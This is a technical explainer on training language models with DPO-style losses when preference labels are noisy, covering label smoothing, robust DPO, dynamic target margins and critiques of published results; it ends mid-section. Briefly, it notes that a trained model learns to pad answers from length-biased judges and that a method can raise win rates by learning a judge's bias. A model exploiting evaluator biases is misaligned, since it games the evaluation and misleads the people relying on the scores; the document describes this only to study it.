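# Training on unreliable preference pairs: reliability weights, dynamic margins and posteriors over label direction

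## What makes a preference pair unreliable, and what it does to training

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model. By then the model can write fluent text and follow instructions, and developers adjust it towards the answers people prefer. They train it on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The labels may come from a paid annotator, a user of a chat service, or another language model acting as judge.

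Ordinary training trusts every preference label equally. But some labels reflect misclicks, arbitrary choices between equally good answers, judges' biases or differences of taste. Several recent methods therefore try to estimate how reliable each pair's label is, and change the pair's effect on the model accordingly. To explain these methods, we first need to describe the effect a single pair has in ordinary training.

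### From a pair to a loss

The standard description of a preference is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden number r(x, y), the reward, and lets the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.50, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The model therefore already allows for some inconsistent labels. With a reward difference of 0.5, the better response loses 38% of comparisons, and training on many such labels still recovers the right difference. Training suffers when labels are wrong more often, or more systematically, than the reward difference implies.

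The older training procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to the pairs and then trains the language model to earn high rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model can fill both roles. Their derivation starts from the goal of the second step, which is to raise the expected reward while paying a penalty, scaled by a constant β, for moving away from the reference policy π₀. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the starting model. The policy π that best meets this goal multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales the results by a factor Z(x), so that they sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

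r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends on the prompt alone and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. With y₁ for the chosen response and y₂ for the rejected one, the difference that remains is the implicit margin:

m = β [ log( π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x) ) − log( π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x) ) ]

If m is positive, training has moved the model towards the chosen response more than towards the rejected one. The model's probability for the recorded direction is σ(m), and direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises its negative logarithm, L = −log σ(m).

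### How hard one pair pushes

The derivative of the sigmoid is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), so the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is −(1 − σ(m)), or −σ(−m). This is negative, so gradient descent raises m. The size of the derivative, σ(−m), is the pair's push. The remaining factor in the gradient determines which parameters move to make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the push scales how far they move.

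The push is always between 0 and 1, so it never changes sign. It is largest when the model's ordering most strongly contradicts the label. Three pairs with different margins illustrate this.

| Pair | Implicit margin m | Model's probability for the label, σ(m) | Push under DPO, σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Pair C gets more than seven times as much weight in the update as pair A. This is sensible if the labels are clean, because the model has most to learn from pairs it orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version of the method without this weighting can make the model degenerate. But if C's label is flipped, one of the strongest updates in the batch trains the model on an error. C may equally be a correct pair that the model has not yet learned, and the margin of −2 is the same in both cases. Methods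 for unreliable labels differ mainly in how they treat pairs like C.

At the first step of DPO, the model and the reference policy are identical, so every pair has a margin of zero, like B. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also notes that preference probabilities begin close to 0.5. A flipped pair moves towards C only as the model learns the opposite ordering from the other pairs, and its push grows from 0.50 to 0.88 as it moves.

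### Four kinds of unreliable label

The simplest case is a random flip. An annotator compares two answers to a question about the capital of Australia, one with Canberra and one with Sydney, and clicks the wrong button. *ROPO* (2024) states the usual formal assumption that the recorded label is the reverse of the true one with probability ε, whatever the pair contains. Because the pair has a true label, reversing a flipped label would fully correct the error.

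Reversing the label does not help when two responses are tied. Suppose two translations of a sentence are both correct and differ only by a comma. If the form has no option for a tie, the annotator has to pick one, and the opposite label would be just as arbitrary. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) also counts pairs of equally bad responses as ties. Training on a tied pair should push the model very little towards either response.

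Systematic bias is harder to deal with than random label flips because its errors favor the same kind of answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested the classic example, a bias toward length, on 23 answers that contained a numbered list. Each answer was padded with a rephrased copy of its own list, which added no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each wrongly rated the padded version higher in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two. Those judges are now old, but the mechanism is general. Random flips partly cancel out across a large dataset, while a consistent preference for padding becomes clearer as pairs are added, and the trained model learns to pad.

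In the fourth case, annotators disagree because their tastes differ, not because anyone has made a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response gives 356 words of considerations, the other answers in 53, and annotators split according to how much detail they like. The paper examines the individual votes behind two human-labelled datasets and finds diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Among the disagreements examined by hand, verbosity played a part in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%. A binary label on such a pair records one group's taste. If 60% of people prefer the long answer, the margin that matches their preferences is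 only 0.4.

These kinds are not sharply separated. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that people often give an answer without holding any preference, or form one on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. An apparent difference in values may therefore be closer to a tie. In their analysis of two feedback datasets, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This figure measures how easily the majority verdict can change and is not an error rate.

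### How common bad labels are

Cao and colleagues write that often between 20% and 40% of the pairs in modern datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent. They credit the figure to the abstract of *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024). Gao and colleagues compiled it from earlier papers rather than measuring it themselves, and those papers' figures count rather different things.

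For human labels they list 19 to 37%, citing Zheng and colleagues, and describe the labellers as crowd workers. Zheng and colleagues actually used 58 people, mostly graduate students, and regard them as experts. The 19% and 37% are disagreement rates, corresponding to 81% and 63% agreement between humans. The 81% figure leaves out ties. The 63% figure counts it as a disagreement when one judge calls a tie and the other picks a winner, and under that rule two random judges would agree only a third of the time.

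The rate at which two people disagree is also higher than the rate at which either one is wrong. If a preference pair has a right answer and each person independently picks the wrong one with probability e, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so a disagreement rate of 19% corresponds to an error rate of about 11%.

Other entries in the 20 to 40% range measure how often a model disagreed with human labels. Gao and colleagues give 26.3% and 34.8% for two datasets of human preferences. Both numbers trace back to *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), whose 13-billion-parameter reward model predicted the human choice in 73.7% of pairs in one dataset and 65.2% in the other. The numbers Gao and colleagues give are the shares of pairs where that model failed to match the human label, and the labels themselves contain errors. The 20 to 40% range is therefore best treated as a historical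 collection of disagreement rates among the people and models that did the rating around 2023.

Newer estimates vary far more. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels at odds with a classifier's predictions, to five public datasets. Cleanlab flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39.0% of HH-RLHF and 47.8% of SHP. Nobody verified that the flagged labels were errors, and the labels were for single responses, not pairs. The rates may differ partly because some datasets' labels are harder to predict.

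In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, three model judges labelled pairs and four people then reviewed 100 of them. Where the people reached a consensus, the model label matched it in 77.4% of the pairs on which the judges had been unanimous and in 57.9% of those on which they had split. Both figures are rough, since each group had at most fifty pairs. More than a fifth of the unanimous labels went against the human consensus, so agreement among judges is weak evidence that a label is correct. None of these sources gives a noise rate that a method could safely use as input.

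### What wrong labels do to the trained model

Gao and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they used a large reward model to define the correct direction of every pair, then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels. They trained a 770-million-parameter model on these labels with DPO, for summarisation and dialogue. They measured how often the trained model's output scored higher than the starting model's on test prompts, using the same reward model.

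In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Cao and colleagues cite a loss of tens of points for ten points of noise, which is accurate only above 40%. Even at 45% noise, the model was better after training than before. Random flips did about as much harm as errors concentrated on close pairs. However, Gao and colleagues did not test a systematic bias, such as length bias, and their model was small even for 2024.

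A simple calculation is consistent with learning surviving 45% flipped labels. Suppose many similar pairs share a margin m, measured in the true direction, and a fraction ε of their labels are reversed. On average, the correct labels raise m in proportion to (1 − ε)σ(−m) and the reversed labels lower it in proportion to εσ(m), so the net effect is proportional to 1 − ε − σ(m). The margin therefore settles where σ(m) = 1 − ε, which is about 1.4 for ε = 0.2, about 0.4 for ε = 0.4, and zero for ε = 0.5. Random flips below 50% shrink the learned margin but don't reverse it. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) observed the same pattern in reward models, whose probabilities moved towards 0.5 as more labels were flipped.

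This balance requires the model to treat similar pairs alike. A model large enough to memorise individual pairs can fit each label separately, and a flipped pair then keeps shifting its parameters until the model reproduces the error. This kind of memorisation is Pan and colleagues' main objection to ordinary training on noisy preferences.

### The data and tests behind most results

UltraFeedback is a common source of both training pairs and test prompts. Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 prompts, drew four responses to each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Researchers usually make a pair by taking the top-scored response as chosen and one of the other three as rejected. The score gap is the difference between their scores.

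AlpacaEval 2 has a model judge compare a system's answers with those of a fixed baseline model and reports the share of wins. Longer answers win more often, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for this. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, a logistic regression predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the system and the difference in length. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the effect of length removed. The correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous models, from 0.93 to 0.98. Arena-Hard also has a model judge compare answers with a baseline's, using 500 demanding prompts from Chatbot Arena users.

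Some papers replace the fixed baseline with same-data DPO, a model trained with plain DPO on the same pairs. Cho and colleagues do this in their main results, where 50% means no gain over DPO.

All these scores come from model judges. Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. But the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) reports that even judges fine-tuned for the task still favour certain answer positions and formats. When similar models label the training pairs and grade the result, a method can raise its win rate just by learning the judge's bias.

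## One noise rate for the whole dataset: label smoothing and debiased losses

The simplest correction for wrong labels assumes that the errors are random flips at a single rate ε, so a developer needs only one number for the whole dataset and doesn't have to judge individual pairs. Two variants of DPO make this assumption. Both start with the ordinary loss for the recorded direction, L(m) = −log σ(m). One adds a little of the loss for the opposite direction, L(−m), and the other subtracts it.

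### Adding the opposite loss

Eric Mitchell, one of the authors of the original DPO paper, proposed conservative DPO in a note in 2023. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, write his loss as

L_conservative = (1 − ε) L(m) + ε L(−m)

This is label smoothing, a standard way to keep classifiers from becoming overconfident. Training aims for a probability of 1 − ε for the recorded direction instead of 1. The first term pushes towards the label with strength (1 − ε)σ(−m), and the second pushes away from it with strength εσ(m). Since σ(m) = 1 − σ(−m), the difference simplifies to

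push = σ(−m) − ε

Smoothing therefore subtracts the same amount from every pair's push. With ε = 0.1, the pushes of A, B and C fall to 0.02, 0.40 and 0.78. The push reaches zero at m = log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and reduces the margin beyond that point. Under plain DPO the push never reaches zero, so a model that can memorise a pair keeps widening its margin. Smoothing limits how far the model can memorise any label, whether flipped or correct.

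### Subtracting the opposite loss

Chowdhury and colleagues object that smoothing biases the loss. When a share ε of the labels is flipped, the smoothed loss does not average out to the loss that correct labels would have given. They designed robust DPO so that it does:

L_robust = [ (1 − ε) L(m) − ε L(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

To see why this works, take a pair whose margin in the true direction is m. With probability 1 − ε the label is correct, and the numerator is (1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m). With probability ε the label is flipped, and the numerator is (1 − ε)L(−m) − εL(m). When we average the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, the L(−m) terms cancel and the coefficient of L(m) is (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε. Dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves L(m), the loss on the clean label.

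For example, at m = 2 the clean loss is 0.127. With ε = 0.1, the robust loss is −0.123 for a correct label and 2.377 for a flipped one. Weighted by their probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, these average to 0.127. The argument does not depend on the formula for L, so the same correction also works for other preference losses and for training a separate reward model.

The push is now

push = σ(−m) + ε / (1 − 2ε)

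At ε = 0.1 the added constant is 0.125.

| Pair | Margin m | DPO | Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| C | −2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.01 |

Under the robust loss, the magnitude of the gradient with respect to a pair's margin stays above 0.125 however large the margin becomes, so the loss on a single pair has no minimum. At ε = 0.4 this bound is 2, twice the largest gradient that DPO can produce.

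Smoothing restrains every update and debiasing amplifies it, but neither distinguishes C from A by reliability. Each method shifts all the pushes by one constant, so C's remains the largest. Smoothing even increases C's push relative to A's, from about seven times as large to about 40 times, because subtracting the constant removes most of A's small push and little of C's.

### Ninety correct labels and ten flipped ones

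Robust DPO is unbiased only on average across pairs, so its effect is easier to see in a group. Suppose the model already has a margin of 2 in the true direction on 100 similar pairs, and ten of the labels are flipped. The 90 correct pairs look like A, and the ten flipped ones look like C.

Plain DPO gives a net push towards the truth of 90 × 0.119 − 10 × 0.881, or 1.9. The robust loss gives 90 × 0.244 − 10 × 1.006, or 11.9, the same as DPO would give if all 100 labels were correct. The conservative loss gives 90 × 0.019 − 10 × 0.781, or −6.1, so it lowers a correct margin, and the group settles at about 1.5 instead of the 2.2 it would reach under plain DPO. Smoothing makes the shrinkage worse when the flips are random and the model cannot memorise them.

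The robust loss gets its result by pushing harder on every pair, including the ten with wrong labels. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that a flipped pair moves the model further in the wrong direction under their loss than under DPO. They rely on correct labels outnumbering flipped ones. If the model memorises individual pairs, that majority does not help, and the robust loss keeps pushing on a flipped pair even after the model has learned the error.

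### How random flips shrink a learned preference

The true direction of each of the 100 pairs above is certain, but most real preferences are partial. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) derives the best DPO margin for a pair in that case. That margin is the log-odds of the rate at which the training labels favour the first response, whether or not those labels are right.

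Suppose 90% of people prefer the first response, and 20% of labels are then flipped. The first response is labeled the winner if someone prefers it and the label is not flipped, or if someone prefers the other and the label is flipped, which has probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. DPO therefore learns a margin of log(0.74/0.26), or 1.05, instead of the correct log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. Smoothing with ε = 0.2 reduces the margin further, to 0.59, but debiasing with ε = 0.2 restores it to 2.20.

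Stronger preferences lose a larger share of their margin. A 60% preference becomes 56%, and its margin falls by about two fifths, from 0.41 to 0.24, while the stronger preference loses more than half of its margin. For weak preferences, the margin is multiplied by roughly 1 − 2ε. A developer can largely undo that shrinkage by lowering β, because the change in the model's log-probabilities is the margin divided by β. Ordinary tuning of β may therefore already provide some of the correction, and a comparison with a badly tuned DPO model would overstate the benefit of the robust loss.

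Smoothing shrinks the margin more than the noise model requires. If labels flip at rate ε, the probability of the recorded label is (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m), and minimising the negative logarithm of this expression would also recover the 90% preference. Chowdhury and colleagues show that conservative DPO replaces the logarithm of this average with the average of the two logarithms. The result is an upper bound on the exact loss, but its minimum is at a smaller margin. Expectation-maximisation, which a later section explains, uses the exact likelihood and replaces the constant 1 − ε with a separate estimate for each pair.

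### When the noise rate is wrong, or not a single rate

The theory behind robust DPO assumes that ε is known and below 0.5. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation. If the labels favour a response at rate q, the robust loss trains the model towards a probability of (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε) for that response. This probability is too far from 0.5 if ε is overestimated and too close if it is underestimated.

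In the example above, q is 0.74 and the right value of ε is 0.2. A guess of 0.1 gives a probability of 0.80 and a margin of 1.39, so part of the shrinkage remains. A guess of 0.3 gives 1.1, which isn't a valid probability, and the margin grows without limit. This unlimited growth starts at a guess of 0.26, so guessing too high is much more dangerous than guessing too low. *Provably Robust DPO* avoids the problem in its guarantees by assuming that the model's outputs are bounded. The target probability under smoothing is always between 0 and 1, which is a reason to prefer smoothing when the noise rate is unknown.

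Even the right ε does not recover the information lost to flipped labels. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, which is 1.6 times at 10% noise, 2.8 times at 20%, and 25 times at 40%. They derive this for a simplified class of models whose starting policy covers the relevant responses well, so it is a guide to how fast the required number of pairs grows with noise, not to how many a real training run needs.

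A noise rate that is correct on average can also be wrong for almost every pair. Suppose the true preference is 90% for every pair, but half the pairs have clean labels and the other half have 20% flips, so ε = 0.1 is correct for the dataset as a whole. On the noisy half, the robust loss leads to a probability of 0.80, which is too low. The correction does more damage on the clean half, where it leads to (0.9 − 0.1)/0.8 = 1 and so pushes the model from a 90% preference towards certainty.

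Systematic bias is worse, because the flip rate then depends on which response is better. Qu and colleagues write the general case with two rates for each pair, one for each direction. Suppose 60% of people prefer the short answer, and a judge biased towards length flips 30% of the labels that should favour the short answer but none of those that should favour the long one. The labels then favour the short answer in only 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of cases, and DPO learns the wrong order. If a developer correctly measures the overall flip rate of 18% and uses it as ε in the robust loss, the learned probability for the short answer drops further, to (0.42 − 0.18)/0.64 = 0.375. No ε below 0.5 can correct the order once most of the labels on a group of pairs favour the wrong response.

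### Tests of the two losses

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested their method under conditions that match its assumptions. They had a GPT-2 model complete the openings of film reviews and used a sentiment classifier to label the more positive of two completions as preferred. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, to exclude near-ties, and flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps, the mean reward was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.99 for robust DPO. DPO trained on clean labels also reached 0.99.

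Smoothing did worse than no correction, as expected from its effect on the margin. When 40% of labels are flipped and the true direction is certain, smoothing with ε = 0.4 lowers the margin at which training settles from about 0.4 to 0.08, which leaves almost nothing to learn from. Smoothing did help when the researchers trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning. The mean reward was 0.78 without a correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with debiasing.

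They also trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, whose noise rate is unknown. Robust DPO worked best with ε = 0.1, out of four values tried. With Llama-2-7B as the model and GPT-4 as the judge, robust DPO improved the starting model's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for conservative DPO. The comparison somewhat favors robust DPO, because conservative DPO used the ε that worked best for robust DPO. The experiment also cannot show whether 10% of the labels were flipped, because raising ε in the robust loss increases the gradient from every pair, which can help for reasons unrelated to noise.

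### Two losses under one name

Later papers often use robust DPO as a baseline and abbreviate it to rDPO, but they do not always mean the same loss. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces γ-PO, which varies the target margin by pair. It credits rDPO to Chowdhury and colleagues, but the formula it prints has a plus sign before the opposite loss and no division by 1 − 2ε, which is conservative DPO in the original paper. Because of this mistake, a theorem meant to relate γ-PO to rDPO actually relates it to label smoothing. Readers cannot tell from the printed formula which loss produced the rDPO scores in the paper's tables.

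The PLC-DPO paper leaves it unclear which method its rDPO baseline is. Cho and colleagues report separate scores for conservative DPO and rDPO, and their survey of related work correctly credits robust DPO to Chowdhury and colleagues. But their list of baselines cites Park and colleagues (2024) for rDPO, and that paper is about separating length from quality in DPO. Sun and colleagues include Park's length-regularised method as a separate baseline, under the nearly identical name R-DPO. Cho and colleagues may have cited the wrong paper, or their baseline may correct for length rather than noise.

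Other papers use the original names. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) calls the smoothed loss conservative DPO and credits the unbiased version to Chowdhury and colleagues, and Qu and colleagues draw the same distinction. The two doubtful baselines can be identified from the code that both groups have released. A plus sign before the opposite loss means smoothing, a minus sign means debiasing, and a length-difference term means Park's method. With ε = 0.1, smoothing and debiasing already differ by a factor of twelve in how hard they push on pair A.

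## Target margins that change with the pair

Label smoothing and debiasing change every pair's push by the same constant. A target margin changes it by an amount that depends on the pair. The loss subtracts the target γ from the implicit margin before applying the sigmoid:

L = −log σ(m − γ), so push = σ(γ − m)

Setting γ to zero gives DPO. Raising γ increases every push, as the three example pairs show.

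| Pair | Margin m | Push, γ = 0 | Push, γ = 0.5 | Push, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| C | −2 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Training doesn't stop when m reaches the target γ. The push is still 0.50 there, and it approaches zero only as m grows further. Stopping at a target requires a different loss, such as identity preference optimization (IPO), which *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) describes as minimising the squared distance between m and 1/2. IPO lowers the margin of pair A, which is above 1/2, and pushes C five times as hard as B.

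### Fixed margins and margins from scores

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, uses the same γ for every pair. It also drops the reference policy and replaces m with β times the difference between the two responses' average per-token log-probabilities, so this value is not zero for every pair at the start of training.

A fixed target margin exaggerates the preference in the labels. If 90% of labels favour one response, DPO settles at a learned margin of 2.20, and adding a target margin of γ = 0.5 raises this to 2.63. For a 60% preference, the learned margin rises from 0.41 to 0.53. A fixed target margin therefore offsets some of the shrinkage that random label flips cause, without estimating which labels are wrong.

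ODPO, or DPO with an offset, keeps DPO's implicit margin and sets a larger γ where the preference is stronger, for instance where the score gap is wider. For datasets without scores, *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses comparisons that record which of two preference pairs has the stronger preference. It uses the reward difference on the weaker pair as the target margin for the stronger one.

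### How γ-PO sets each margin

γ-PO, the method of Sun and colleagues, needs neither scores nor strength labels. Their example is a question about relieving work stress. Hiking at weekends and stretching during breaks are both sensible answers, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, so the pair is ambiguous. Sharing worries with friends or family against getting drunk, at 0.8 and 0.1, is a clear pair. γ-PO gives clear pairs larger target margins and ambiguous pairs smaller ones. It judges clarity by the implicit margin of the model in training, so a "confident" pair is one that the model already orders as the label does.

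The method works on 256 margins at a time, taken from the current batch and a queue of recent ones. It gives each pair a share p of a fixed total, with the shares summing to one, and sets the pair's target to

γᵢ = 256 pᵢ γ₀

Equal shares give every pair the starting margin γ₀, and the average is γ₀ whatever the shares are. γ-PO chooses the shares that minimise

average of [ −log σ(mᵢ − γᵢ) ] + τ Σ pᵢ log(256 pᵢ)

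The last sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the shares and a uniform distribution. It is zero when all the shares are equal, and τ sets the penalty for departing from equality. (The main formula in the paper has a minus sign before this term, which would reward unequal shares. The gradient in its appendix has the plus sign that the explanation requires.)

The first term explains why confident pairs gain. Raising a pair's target increases its loss at a rate equal to its push. At γ = 0.5 that rate is 0.18 for A and 0.92 for C. Since the total is fixed, moving some of the target from C to A lowers the average loss. Setting the derivatives equal across pairs gives the condition for the best shares:

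γᵢ is proportional to exp( −(γ₀/τ) σ(γᵢ − mᵢ) )

Sun and colleagues reach this solution with 20 rounds of a multiplicative update, which shrinks the shares with a high gradient and rescales the rest. The extra computation lengthens training by less than 1%. For A, B and C alone, with γ₀ = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, the targets are 0.69, 0.46 and 0.34.

The same condition limits how far the targets can spread. The push is always between 0 and 1, so the largest target is at most exp(γ₀/τ) times the smallest. That factor is small at the paper's settings. However, SimPO's public code specifies the margin as a multiple of β, and the paper's γ₀ values may follow that convention. The last column of the table allows for this.

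| Model | γ₀ | τ | Largest target ÷ smallest, at most | The same, if γ₀ is a multiple of β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.4 | 10 | 1.04 | 1.49 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.15 | 10 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.5 | 20 | 1.03 | 1.28 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.3 | 3 | 1.11 | 2.72 |

For Mistral, the targets differ by at most 4% under either reading, which changes each pair's push by at most about 0.004. Unless the released code differs from the published equations, γ-PO on Mistral is SimPO with an almost fixed margin. In a test on Gemma, all three benchmark scores rose as τ increased to 20 and then fell, so the best setting also kept the targets fairly close together.

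### A smaller target barely restrains a flipped pair

If a method could vary the targets freely, cutting C's target from 0.5 to zero would lower its push only from 0.92 to 0.88, because the sigmoid is nearly flat that far from its centre. Halving C's push would require a target of about −2.2, and γ-PO cannot produce negative targets. Cutting B's target from 0.5 to zero would have more effect, lowering its push from 0.62 to 0.50. Raising A's target from 0.5 to 1 would increase its push by almost half, from 0.18 to 0.27.

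So if a variable margin helps against flipped labels, it does so mainly by strengthening the correct pairs around them. In the earlier example of 90 correct pairs like A and ten flipped pairs like C, most of the benefit comes from having a margin at all. Plain DPO has a net push towards the truth of 1.9, and a fixed target of 0.5 raises it to 7.2. Moving the flipped pairs' share of the target to the correct pairs, which keeps the average at 0.5, raises it only to 8.4.

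This calculation also assumes that a large implicit margin indicates a correct label. A model that has memorised a flipped pair also gives that pair a large positive margin, and γ-PO then raises the pair's target.

### The comparison with label smoothing

Sun and colleagues argue that γ-PO is a form of label smoothing in which ε adapts to the pair, with more smoothing for ambiguous pairs. They set the γ-PO loss equal to a smoothed loss with the fixed margin γ₀ and solve for ε. With δ = γᵢ − γ₀ for the change in the target, their theorem gives

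ε ≈ δ σ(γ₀ − m) / [ log(1 + e^(γ₀ + m)) − log(1 + e^(γ₀ − m)) ]

The theorem assumes that δ is much smaller in magnitude than m. Ambiguous pairs have m near zero, so the assumption fails for the pairs that matter most to the argument. At m = 0 the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined. According to the paper, a large majority of training pairs have margins near zero.

The formula also gives ε the wrong sign for many ambiguous pairs. When m is positive, the denominator is positive, so a reduced target gives a negative ε. For example, if a pair has m = 0.5 and its target drops from 0.5 to zero, equating the two losses exactly gives ε = −0.35. A negative ε subtracts the loss for the opposite label, whereas smoothing adds it. The formula also gives a positive ε to a confident pair with a raised target, so it smooths the pairs that γ-PO is meant to sharpen.

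For pair C, the numerator and denominator are both negative, so the sign is right, and the exact value is 0.19. But two losses can be equal at one point and still have different gradients. Smoothing with ε = 0.19 reduces C's push to 0.71, while γ-PO with a target of zero leaves it at 0.88.

Gradients determine the update, so it makes more sense to equate the pushes:

ε = [ σ(γ₀ − m) − σ(γᵢ − m) ] / [ σ(γ₀ − m) + σ(γ₀ + m) ]

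This denominator is always positive, so a reduced target now always gives a positive ε. Cutting the target from 0.5 to zero corresponds to smoothing of 0.10 for B and 0.04 for C. The claim is therefore partly right, since γ-PO weakens ambiguous pairs as mild smoothing would, and weakens them more than it weakens C. Raising A's target to 1 gives ε = −0.08, an amplification like that of the debiased loss. Because the average target is fixed, reducing some targets always amplifies other pairs.

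The match also holds only at the pair's current margin. Smoothing eventually reverses the push, but a target margin never does.

### γ-PO's own results

Sun and colleagues had each of the four models write five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. A reward model scored the answers, and the best and worst formed the training pair. This selection removes many close pairs, so the test contains fewer ambiguous pairs than ordinary data would.

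| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: SimPO → γ-SimPO | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 54.3 → 55.4 | 46.6 → 48.7 | 31.5 → 37.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.3 → 31.2 | 30.8 → 33.0 | 20.7 → 22.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.9 → 72.0 | 64.5 → 65.9 | 55.3 → 62.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.3 → 39.0 | 28.2 → 34.3 | 59.0 → 64.8 |

All twelve scores are higher with γ-PO. The paper's headline gain of 4.4% is relative, and it compares γ-SimPO with the best other method on each score.

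The AlpacaEval scores have standard errors of about 1.4 to 1.5 points, so the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2 points if the two evaluations are independent. The raw gains for Llama, Mistral and Gemma are 1.4 to 2.2 points, or about one standard error. Qwen's gain of 6.1 points is about three standard errors. On Arena-Hard, the 95% intervals of SimPO and γ-SimPO overlap for Mistral but not for the other three models. These error estimates reflect the sampling of test prompts, not variation between training runs.

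Qwen has the lowest τ, which allows the widest spread of targets, so its gain is the most likely to come from varying them. The Mistral gain may instead come from using a smaller margin that barely varied between pairs. γ-SimPO used γ₀ = 0.15 there, while the search range the paper lists for the SimPO baseline starts at 0.3.

A similar problem affects γ-PO's gains over plain DPO, which average between 1.1 and 6.2 points on the four models. DPO has no target margin, so the comparison combines the effect of adding a margin with the effect of varying it. Including DPO with a fixed margin in the comparison would separate the two effects.

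The test with flipped labels used only Mistral. The baselines were a noise-corrected SimPO (rSimPO) and β-SimPO, which adjusts β for each batch and samples pairs less often when their margins are far from a chosen level. The table gives the average of the three benchmark scores.

| Labels flipped | SimPO | rSimPO | β-SimPO | γ-SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.9 | 27.1 | 27.7 | 29.0 |
| 10% | 24.9 | 25.9 | 25.5 | 26.3 |
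| 20% | 23.1 | 24.1 | 24.4 | 24.7 |

γ-SimPO has the highest average at each noise rate, and Sun and colleagues conclude that it handles flipped data better. But its lead over SimPO shrinks from 2.1 points on the original labels to 1.6 points with 20% flipped, and the lead should grow if the method protects against flips. At 20%, β-SimPO is ahead on both AlpacaEval scores, and γ-SimPO's 0.3-point lead over it in the average comes from Arena-Hard. The paper gives no standard errors for this test, but 0.3 points is small compared with the standard errors for the same model in the main results.

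### Strengthening the close pairs instead

Rho recommends almost the reverse. Margin-adaptive DPO, or MADPO, treats a small gap as a sign that the pair is hard and informative, and it strengthens such pairs while weakening easy ones. It first trains an ordinary reward model on the preference pairs, then uses that model's score gap h, chosen minus rejected, to weight the DPO loss:

w(h) = σ(c·h) / σ(h) if h > −T, and w(h) = 1 otherwise

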